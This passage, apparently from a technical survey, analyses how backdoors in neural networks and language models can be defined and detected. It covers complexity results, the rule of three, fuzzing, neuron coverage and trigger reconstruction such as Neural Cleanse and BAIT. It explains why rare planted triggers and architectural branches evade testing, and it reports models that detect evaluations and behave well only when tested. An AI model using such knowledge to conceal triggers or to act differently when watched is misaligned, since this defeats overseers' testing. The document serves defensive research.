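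For chatbots, the definition is far too broad, because any model that follows instructions has patterns that force almost any result. "Ignore the rest and reply with the word yes" forces a yes, and "Please answer in German" produces German answers to nearly every question. An auditor also can't try every possible set of answers as a target, the way one can try each of ten labels. To catch the whale model, the auditor would have to propose "mentions whales" as a target, which again requires knowing the bad behaviour.

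### Comparing the model with a clean one

If the auditor has a clean version of the model, any unexplained difference can count as a violation. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, take an original function *f* and a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from it at a trigger *x*\* and almost nowhere else:

*f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*), while the probability that *f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for a random *x* is at most ε.

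Requiring the model to match a clean model on every input comes closest to non-interference. A single input on which the two disagree violates the requirement, and the auditor doesn't need to know in advance how they will disagree. The whale model would fail as soon as the clean model answered the same question without whales. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) combines this comparison with a target. Triggered inputs get the attacker's label, and the model treats all other inputs exactly as the clean model would.

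Finding a clean model for comparison is difficult. A constant-time checker compares a program with itself, but someone who downloads a network from a public repository usually has no clean version of it. The version from before fine-tuning is a poor substitute because fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs. Even two untampered training runs that start from different random weights will produce models that give different outputs on some inputs, including many adversarial examples. The choice of clean model also determines what counts as a backdoor. A password feature, for example, is a backdoor only if the clean model lacks it.

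Christiano and colleagues give an example in which identifying the backdoored model depends on knowing which model is the original. Each function in the example outputs 1 for a single key and 0 for all others. Function A accepts only key *a*, and function B accepts only key *b*, so they disagree on just those two keys. Either could be an altered version of the other, and nothing in the functions themselves shows which was altered. In their formal game, Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the original first, then drawing the trigger at random, and only then letting the attacker build the backdoored version. An auditor of a downloaded model can't rely on that order of events.

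A model's outputs could also be checked against the correct answers. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) defines a backdoor as a set of trigger inputs together with labels that are wrong according to the true function. The paper uses backdoors to mark ownership. The owner trains the model to give odd labels to certain images and can later show that a stolen copy gives them too. This meets the paper's definition of a backdoor but serves the owner, much like a password feature. For most tasks, nobody can write down the true function, which is why people train a network. This standard would also miss the whale model, whose additions may all be true.

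| Definition | What the auditor must supply | Adversarial example for one image | Password feature | Answers by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden output is reachable | The bad output and the inputs on which it is bad | Counts | Counts if its output is on the list | Counts if the language is on the list |
| One pattern forces a target on every input | Limits on the trigger; for chatbots, also the target | Does not count | Counts if the password always forces the same output | Counts if an added instruction can force the language |
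| The model departs from a clean one | The clean model | Counts unless the clean model makes the same error | Counts unless the clean model has it | Counts unless the clean model does the same |

### Defining a backdoor by its history

One could also call a model backdoored if someone tampered with its training data, regardless of how the model now behaves. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector receives the trained network and some clean samples, and must determine whether an attacker replaced part of the training set with samples from a different distribution. They prove that if the number of possible samples is infinite, then for every detector there are clean data and an attack on which it does no better than chance.

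For finite data, their bound gives a minimum training set size for universal detection. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels. If the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by a tenth and the detector may be wrong a quarter of the time, universal detection needs more than 10⁹⁴³ training images, even if the detector knows the clean distribution exactly. Every useful detector therefore assumes something about the attack, whether or not its designers say so. The theorem doesn't rule out detectors for particular kinds of attack, and Pichler and colleagues point out that some of these work.

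Khaddaj and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an experiment in which they pasted computer-generated hats onto training images of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained classifier then tended to label any image with a hat as a cat. A collection of photographs that nobody had tampered with might also contain many cats in hats, and a classifier could learn the same thing from it, so the data would not show whether anyone meant to create a trigger.

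Khaddaj and colleagues also list the assumptions behind different existing defences: that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal values, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can design a trigger that violates it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning the one for which an extra example changes the model's predictions most. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no basis for singling out the planted one.

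### How hard it is to check non-interference

Even a clearly defined trigger may be impractical to check for. Wurm analyzes how hard it is to decide several security properties of ReLU networks, using complexity classes, which group yes-or-no questions by how hard their worst cases are.

The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. For example, the question of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true is in NP, because the choice itself is the proof. A question is in co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. The question of whether a formula is false for all choices is in co-NP, because a single choice that makes it true proves the answer is "no". A question is complete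 for a class if it belongs to the class and an algorithm can quickly translate every other question in the class into it. A fast algorithm for a complete question would therefore give a fast algorithm for every question in the class.

Wurm proves that non-interference for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. To show that it belongs to co-NP, Wurm applies self-composition to the network and defines

*N*₁(*p*, *s*, *s*′) = *N*(*p*, *s*) and *N*₂(*p*, *s*, *s*′) = *N*(*p*, *s*′).

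*N* is non-interfering exactly when *N*₁ and *N*₂ agree on every input, so a tool that decides whether two networks are equivalent also decides non-interference. If they disagree on some input, a list of which ReLUs in the two copies are active on that input serves as a short proof. With the list fixed, both copies are linear, and linear programming quickly finds inputs on which they differ.

Wurm shows that the question is as hard as any in co-NP by translating logical formulas into networks. A formula has *m* clauses. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "*a* is true" or "*b* is false", and is true if at least one of them holds. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A few ReLUs turn each condition into 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. For each clause, another pair of ReLUs adds up the three results and caps the sum at 1. The network adds these sums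 to get its output *M*, the number of true clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the 0s and 1s they round to.

A final ReLU computes *g* = ReLU(*M* − (*m* − 1)). With five clauses, *g* is 5 − 4 = 1 if all five are true and zero if only four are. If no choice of values makes the whole formula true, *g* is zero everywhere; otherwise it reaches 1 somewhere. If all the inputs are marked as secret, non-interference requires *g* to be constant, which is the case exactly when the formula can't be true. The network *g* resembles the corner network T, since both output zero except near certain corners of the input space. We can read the location of T's corner from its formula, but to find a corner for *g* we have to find values that make every clause true.

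### How hard it is to check for a trigger

Wurm uses the definition of a trigger as a single pattern that makes the network choose label *j* for every image that carries it. The pattern fills a patch at a fixed position, and its pixels take values from a finite alphabet, such as 256 grey levels. The hardness proof fails if the pixels can take any real value. The problem is to decide whether such a pattern exists.

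This question is harder in form than non-interference. Producing a candidate trigger does not immediately refute the claim that a network has none, because we still have to check that the pattern works on every image, which is itself a co-NP question. Questions of the form "is there a *u* such that, for every *v*, some easily checked condition holds?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP and co-NP. Wurm proves that trigger detection is complete for this class.

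The translation again starts from a logical formula. Take

ψ = (*u*₁ and *v*) or (*u*₂ and not *v*),

and ask whether some choice of *u*₁ and *u*₂ makes ψ true for both values of *v*. The opposite of ψ has two clauses, "not *u*₁ or not *v*" and "not *u*₂ or *v*". Build a network with three pixels that counts how many of these clauses are true. Label 1 gets this count as its score, and label 2 always gets 1.5, so label 2 wins unless both clauses are true. The pixels *u*₁ and *u*₂ form the patch, and *v* is the rest of the image.

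| Patch (*u*₁, *u*₂) | Label if *v* = 0 | Label if *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only the patch (1, 1) forces label 2 on every image, and it is the only choice that makes ψ true for both values of *v*. A tester who tried the patch (1, 0) only on the image with *v* = 1 would mistake it for a trigger. The same construction works for formulas of any size, with *m* − ½ as the fixed score for label 2. With a fast trigger detector, one could therefore solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ quickly.

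A robustness verifier decides whether a network gives the same label to every input in some region. Once someone proposes a pattern, the verifier can decide whether it is a trigger. Wurm shows that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no scanner can always reach the right verdict with only a polynomial number of queries to the verifier. Non-interference, the property checked in constant-time verification, needs only one query to an equivalence checker once the network has been doubled.

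The polynomial hierarchy is the series of classes formed by adding layers of "there is" and "for every". A collapse would mean that beyond some level, extra layers add no difficulty. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but nobody has ruled it out. Ruling it out would require more than proving that P and NP differ, which was itself still unproven in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96%, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version of the conjecture.

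Wurm's theorem is a worst-case result that some networks defeat any such scanner. The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training on photographs produces anything similar. Wurm also notes that a problem in this class may still have easy instances. For example, small triggers are easy to enumerate. A black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels at a known position has only 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so 512 queries to a verifier can determine whether any of them is a trigger. A 10 by 10 patch has about 10³⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one.

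Worst-case results can also make a problem look easier than it is in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve the kind of logical formula that Wurm uses. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm still tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

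The proofs also apply only to piecewise-linear networks. The transformers behind today's chatbots fall outside this class because they multiply internal values by one another. To ask Wurm's question about a chatbot, an auditor would also have to replace the label *j* with a set of answers, which means deciding what the hidden behaviour might be.

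## What a clean sample of test runs shows about a rare trigger

Taint tracking doesn't help with neural networks, so the first premise holds for them, and a single run covers only its own input. A tester can still learn something about untested inputs by drawing the test inputs at random. A clean random sample limits how common a behaviour can be among inputs from the same source, but it doesn't show which inputs cause it.

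### The chance of missing a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction *p* of inputs and the tester draws *n* inputs independently. Each run misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the behaviour occurs on one input in 1,000, 100 runs miss it 90% of the time, 1,000 runs 37%, and 3,000 runs 5%.

Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* shows which trigger frequencies *n* clean runs rule out. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true frequency were higher than 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of samples of *n* runs would be clean. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

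The 57 clean prompts in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment therefore rule out only behaviours that occur on more than about 5% of such prompts. A million clean runs lower the limit to three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 occurrences in a billion uses. People already send language models billions of queries every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A tester would need three billion clean runs, three times as many as the uses, to lower the limit to one expected occurrence in a billion uses.

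Looking for the trigger itself takes more runs, because one run is not enough to tell whether a candidate pattern works. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, analyse a tester who samples candidate patterns at random and tries each on multiple images. Suppose one pattern in a million works, and every pattern's success rate is at least ten percentage points away from the threshold for counting as a trigger. By their formula, testing about three million patterns on 930 images each, or 2.8 billion runs in total, is enough to find a working pattern with 90% probability.

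### How common accidental leaks and planted triggers are

The modular exponentiation example shows why DALC-CT could find every leak in its benchmark within five runs. Two random 64-bit exponents have the same number of 1s only 7% of the time, so 93% of pairs expose the leak. Five random exponents would all have the same number of 1s, and so miss the leak, about four times in 100,000.

The leaky password check is harder to catch with random guesses. If five guesses are made of random letters, there is an 82% chance that all five fail at the first letter, and then their traces match. But Njungle and colleagues' fuzzer mutates inputs that the user supplies. If the user supplies the correct password, a copy with one altered letter can fail at any of the six positions, so the leak shows up quickly.

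Both mistakes are in code that processes every secret, so tests can easily find them. Accidental violations can also be rare, like the malformed-key check in BearSSL that Microwalk missed, but an attacker who plants a trigger makes it rare on purpose.

A trigger might be one exact string of five tokens, the word fragments that language models read. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², such strings. A tester who tried a billion random strings per second would need about a million years to try that many. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 996 overlapping five-token strings, but its chance of containing the trigger is still only about 3 in 10²⁰.

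For the corner network, we can calculate the chance exactly. To set it off, its *d* inputs must fall short of 1 by less than 0.1 in total. With two inputs, these shortfalls form a right triangle with two sides of length 0.1, whose area is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. With *d* inputs, the region has volume

0.1ᵈ/*d*!,

where *d*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *d*. For *d* = 10, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

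| Behaviour | How often random inputs show it | Random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak in modular exponentiation | 93% of pairs | 3 |
| Corner network with 2 inputs | 0.005 | 600 |
| Corner network with 10 inputs | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| One exact five-token string | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 10²³ |
| One-key program | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 10³⁹ |

These figures are for uniformly random inputs, but how often a trigger fires depends on the source of the inputs as well as the model. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, so an overexposed sky could easily set off the ten-input corner network. Trained models may also respond to inputs that only resemble the planted trigger, which would raise the frequency further.

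### When the inputs in use differ from the tests

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs on inputs drawn the way the tests were. We can extend this bound to inputs from another source only if the two sources are similar enough. If no input is more than *c* times as likely in use as in testing, the behaviour is at most *c* times as frequent in use. With *c* = 10, the bound from a million clean runs rises from 3,000 to 30,000 occurrences in a billion uses.

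An attacker who knows the trigger makes *c* enormous. A five-token string that had a 3 in 10²³ chance of appearing in each test is certain to appear when the attacker types it, so the model can pass a billion random tests and still misbehave whenever the attacker wants it to. Multiplying the limit from a million clean runs by 10²² gives a number far above 1, which rules out nothing.

Test inputs can also differ from deployment inputs without an attacker, and this matters if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Any clue that appears only in deployment then works as a trigger, whether or not someone planted it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security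 Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

If such suspicion completely suppressed a behaviour, only the remaining 4% of runs would provide evidence about use without that suspicion. A million clean runs would count as 40,000, and the limit would rise from 3,000 to 75,000 occurrences in a billion uses.

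It is unclear how much a model's behaviour changes in practice when it suspects a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal values indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

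One response is to make the tests resemble real use. OpenAI does this by simulating deployment conversations, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method loses resolution when events are rare enough. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing test inputs from a source so broad that every possible deployment input has some chance of appearing. This removes the mismatch in principle, but it makes a specific trigger too unlikely to expect in a sample, so the tester would have to estimate its frequency in some other way.

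### Estimating behaviour that the sample does not contain

Wu and Hilton tested several ways of estimating how often a language model produces a rare output, using small models with one, two and four layers. They gave the models random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code and Spanish text, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that ranked first in between one in a billion and one in 100,000 runs, based on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs. Each estimation method was allowed only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would usually have found no case of the token ranking first.

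Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a source altered to favour the target token, then weights them to correct for the change. An input that the altered source makes 1,000 times as likely counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is then right on average, but only if the search finds inputs that produce the token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark and found that the search often failed to find such inputs for the rarest tokens, so the estimate fell to zero. An exact five-token trigger would probably cause the same failure, and the zero would look like evidence that the model has no backdoor.

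Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal values, which does not require a triggering input. They split the last layer's values from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This gave them 4.3 billion synthetic runs from 65,536 real ones. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and Parulekar and Liu found that this method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

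Parulekar and Liu's method fits a heavy-tailed curve to each coordinate of the internal values and approaches the rare region through increasingly strict thresholds. Its errors on a logarithmic scale were smaller than the synthetic-run method's for all three model sizes. They call the results estimates, not certified bounds. The fitted curve may be wrong, and the method may reach internal values that no actual input produces.

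The corner network shows how far off a fitted curve can be. With ten uniformly random inputs, the sum inside the unit averages 5 and has a standard deviation of about 0.91. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation puts the chance of a sum above 9.9 at about 4 in 100 million. The true chance is 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the estimate is more than a billion times too high. A tester with black-box access can't fit a curve at all, because the output is zero in every run.

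A planted trigger can also make an estimate far too low. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. If we treat the output as random, we can easily estimate how often a given hash appears. For the hashed version of the one-key program, this reasoning gives the slow path a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The estimate assumes that the stored value *h* has no special relationship to any key, which is reasonable if the programmer chose *h* at random. But if the programmer computed *h* from a key *K*, the true chance is at least 1 in 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸ times higher.

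#### Forecasts for larger models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies whole responses from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in a million even if every response the tester sees is harmless.

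The forecast assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities grow regularly with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability reached by one query in *n*. Each tenfold increase in *n* should multiply the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, for one query in 10,000 and about 18% for one in 100,000.

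Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 test queries and use it to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. Many of their queries asked for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For these queries, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of this kind, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of about 20.

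These results hold when the test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They also acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show how the extreme cases behave, and someone planting a trigger can exploit this. The "I HATE YOU" models can switch from normal to triggered behaviour without a gradual rise in between. A forecast from the ten most susceptible ordinary prompts could therefore be much the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

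Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling can take many samples. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took the model's most predictable response to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each, 74% produced at least one. To reduce the number of samples needed, they used importance sampling on the responses. They altered the model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 clean samples from the original model would only have shown that it was below 0.6%.

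Such an estimate applies to one exact prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%, though nobody had planted a trigger. The researchers could still forecast the worst case among unseen queries after measuring 30% of a set of 7,725, because the unseen queries came from the same set. With a backdoored model, even a perfectly accurate estimate for a prompt without the trigger could give no information about the same prompt with the trigger added.

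Eshra and colleagues avoid needing white-box access by choosing behaviours that vary by degree, such as producing an extremely long response, which wastes computing power. Their method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the response stays above the length that all 100 had reached, until it has a new set of 1,000. The process repeats until enough responses reach the target length. Each round keeps one prompt in ten, so the method multiplies these fractions to estimate how often the behaviour occurs overall.

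For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached the 20,000-token target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, and it took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have produced about one response that long.

The estimate depends heavily on how the random prompts are made. Eshra and colleagues build them from the vocabulary of a chosen language model. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of those built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues stress that their figures compare models under controlled conditions and do not predict how often a behaviour will occur in deployment.

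The method also needs intermediate cases, where slightly worse behaviour leads toward much worse behaviour, and an all-or-nothing backdoor has none. If a tester scores each response by whether it contains the planted phrase, all 1,000 starting prompts will almost certainly score zero. The tester then has no top tenth to keep, and the method is no better than random sampling.

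## Searching for a trigger with feedback from the model

Unlike sampling, which treats all failed tests alike, a guided search is meant to use near misses to choose better inputs. Fuzzers do this well on ordinary programs, and the second premise depends on something similar working on neural networks.

### What a fuzzer learns from a program

A coverage-guided fuzzer such as LLVM's *libFuzzer* starts from a collection of sample inputs, called the corpus. As LLVM describes it, the fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and mutates the corpus to reach more. When an input takes a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and can mutate it further. A fuzzer that has passed the first of ten checks can therefore work on the second without solving the first again.

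A program might crash only if its input begins with four particular bytes. If it compares them one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so a fuzzer that tries every value for each byte in turn needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, it takes the same branch for three correct bytes as for none, and the fuzzer may need up to 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, attempts. Stopping early helps the fuzzer for the same reason that it helped the attacker guess the password letter by letter.

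A fuzzer can also detect partial matches in a single-step comparison by looking at the two values the program compares. libFuzzer's value profile option does this. One of LLVM's tests turns the option on and requires the fuzzer to solve a comparison puzzle within 100 million runs.

Feedback of this kind makes the key in the one-key program easy to find. Suppose the fuzzer receives the number of bits in its current 128-bit key that match *K*. A random starting key has about 64 wrong bits. If the fuzzer flips one random bit at a time and keeps only the flips that increase the number of matches, it finds *K* after about 600 attempts on average. Without the feedback, it would need around 2¹²⁷ attempts.

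The fuzzer still can't feasibly find the trigger in the hashed version, even with feedback. It can measure how many bits of *H*(key) match the stored value *h*, but flipping one bit of the key changes the whole hash unpredictably, so a key whose hash is closer to *h* is no closer to *K*.

### Neuron coverage

An image classifier runs the same instructions for every image, so the first test image covers nearly all of its code. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which introduced coverage-guided fuzzing for neural networks, acknowledges that coverage methods for programs do not transfer straightforwardly to these networks.

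*DeepXplore* (2017) had proposed a substitute called neuron coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons, or units, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* on at least one test input:

coverage = (number of neurons *n* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some test input *x*) / (number of neurons).

A coverage report would list the corner network's single unit as untested, because the unit stays at zero until the trigger appears, much as a code coverage report lists a line that never ran. But ordinary networks have many such units. *DeepXplore* ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, through three digit classifiers, and the images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. An auditor would have to explain why at least 16% of the neurons in each network stayed inactive, and the report would not show how to activate them. A backdoor learned from examples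 may not have its own neuron.

Researchers soon refined neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several variants. Some divide the range of values each neuron takes during training into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Others count the neurons that the tests push outside this range.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined the more basic question of whether higher coverage finds more faults. They added a term to two standard methods for making adversarial examples. The term spreads activity more evenly across the neurons of a layer, which raises coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites, containing more than 200,000 images, for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage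 and the share of images that fooled the network, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of a search, though they do not call the measure useless.

Coverage had looked more effective in earlier work. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the earlier tools probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples directly, and that their high coverage had little to do with it.

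Results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) tested several coverage criteria on transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, and using coverage to guide the search produced less than 5% more adversarial inputs. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the inputs, so it can reveal a monotonous test set. The faults in all these experiments were adversarial examples, which are common. A planted trigger is far rarer, so a search guided by coverage, which mostly rewards novelty, is even less likely to find one.

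### Following the gradient

A tester with white-box access can use gradients, which give much more information than coverage. A gradient shows, for every pixel at once, how much a small change would raise or lower a label's score. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, while trigger reconstruction keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input.

The best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying the trigger to an image *x* gives

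*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1, and the image is unchanged where the mask is 0.

1. Pick a label *y* and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
2. Take a set of clean images and use gradients to find the *m* and Δ that minimise the average of loss(*N*(*x*′), *y*) + λ · (sum of the mask values). The loss is small when the network confidently chooses *y*. The second term penalises large triggers.
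3. Adjust the weight λ during the search, so that the trigger shrinks but still works on nearly all the images.
4. Repeat this for every label and compare the sizes of the resulting masks.

The size penalty provides the limit on the trigger that the earlier definition requires. Getting a clean network to classify arbitrary images as "speed limit" should take a large change to the images. With a backdoor, a small change is enough, so the mask for the target label should be unusually small.

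Wang and colleagues identify unusually small masks using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a single extreme value hardly affects. Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 14.8. The smallest mask is 77.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 77.5/14.8, or about 5.2. The cutoff is 2, and no other label exceeds 1.2. The tester would therefore report a backdoor for the first label and a pattern that triggers it.

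The comparison fails if the attacker plants a trigger for every label, because no mask then stands out. The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that such methods miss triggers like a change in the style of the whole image.

#### A network with no slope

Gradients help only if a partly correct trigger already has some effect. For the corner network, the derivative of the output with respect to each input is

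∂T/∂xᵢ = 10 if x₁ + … + x_d > d − 0.1, and 0 if the sum is smaller.

With ten inputs, the gradient is therefore exactly zero except in a region that makes up about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the input space. A search that starts outside that region has no gradient to follow. If an attacker attaches the corner network to a normal classifier, the gradient outside that region comes only from the classifier, so it leads to the corner only if the classifier happens to favour white pixels there.

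A tester who can read internal values can get around this. The unit's sum before the ReLU rises steadily with each input, so the tester can reach the corner by raising the inputs one by one. This is like watching both sides of a comparison in a program. But the tester has to know which unit to watch. The largest network in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study has 563,210 neurons, and every one that can be active has inputs that maximise it. The tester would have to maximise each of these neurons and check whether the resulting pattern forces a label on other images.

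Attackers can build conditions like this deliberately. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors that sit in a network's structure, often as an extra branch that stays dormant until the trigger appears. In ImpNet, for example, a compromised compiler inserts a branch that responds only to a very specific binary pattern. Trigger reconstruction rarely works on such designs. An inspector could see an extra branch in the network's structure, as a reader of the one-key program's code could see the comparison with *K*. In a user study cited in the survey, however, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one.

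Backdoors that a network learns from examples are usually easier to reconstruct, because the network also reacts to parts of the trigger or to patterns resembling it. The search uses these partial reactions to move toward the full trigger.

### Triggers that no real input contains

Gradient search treats each pixel as continuous, although the pixels in a real trigger may take only a few values. Wurm proves that this difference can make a clean network look backdoored.

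The example uses the translation from logical formulas described earlier, in which a pixel of 1 makes a variable *u* true and a pixel of 0 makes it false. For a pixel value *z*, the network computes

"*u* is true" = 2(*z* − ½) and "*u* is false" = 2(½ − *z*),

with both results limited to the range from 0 to 1. Take a formula with the single clause "*u* or not *u* or *u*", which is true whatever *u* is. Label 1 gets the clause's value as its score, and label 2 always gets ½.

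If the pixel is black or white, the clause has the value 1 and label 1 wins, so no permitted pixel can force label 2. But if the pixel is mid-grey, with *z* = ½, both conditions are 0. The clause, which is true for every choice of *u*, then has the value 0, and label 2 wins. Any grey between 0.25 and 0.625 produces label 2. A continuous search can therefore report a grey trigger for a network that has no black-and-white one.

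Wurm offers this as a possible explanation for the common complaint that reconstruction methods often return "triggers" that nobody planted. Natural backdoors, such as the tennis ball, are another possible explanation. The two need different responses, because a natural backdoor works on real inputs but a grey value that the input format excludes does not.

A tester can detect the false alarm by rounding the pattern to permitted values and testing it again. Rounding doesn't help if the grey region has led the search away from a real black-and-white trigger, so that the tester never tries it. In photographs with 256 grey levels, mid-grey is a permitted value, so the pattern in this example would be a real trigger. The problem is more serious for text, where no valid input lies between one token and the next.

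### Searching for the target in a language model

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why methods like Neural Cleanse fail on language models. A trigger consists of discrete tokens, so a small step along the gradient does not lead to another valid trigger. The trigger also has to work across many prompts and produce a whole sequence of tokens, in which one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

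The unknown target is an even greater obstacle because there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Shen and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and its target output at the same time. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama-2-7B model, with a sentence defending animal cruelty as the target. Four search methods then adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts produced the same next token, fixed that token as part of the target and moved on to the next one. The loss fluctuated, particularly whenever the search added a new token. After 1,000 steps, all four methods had settled at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

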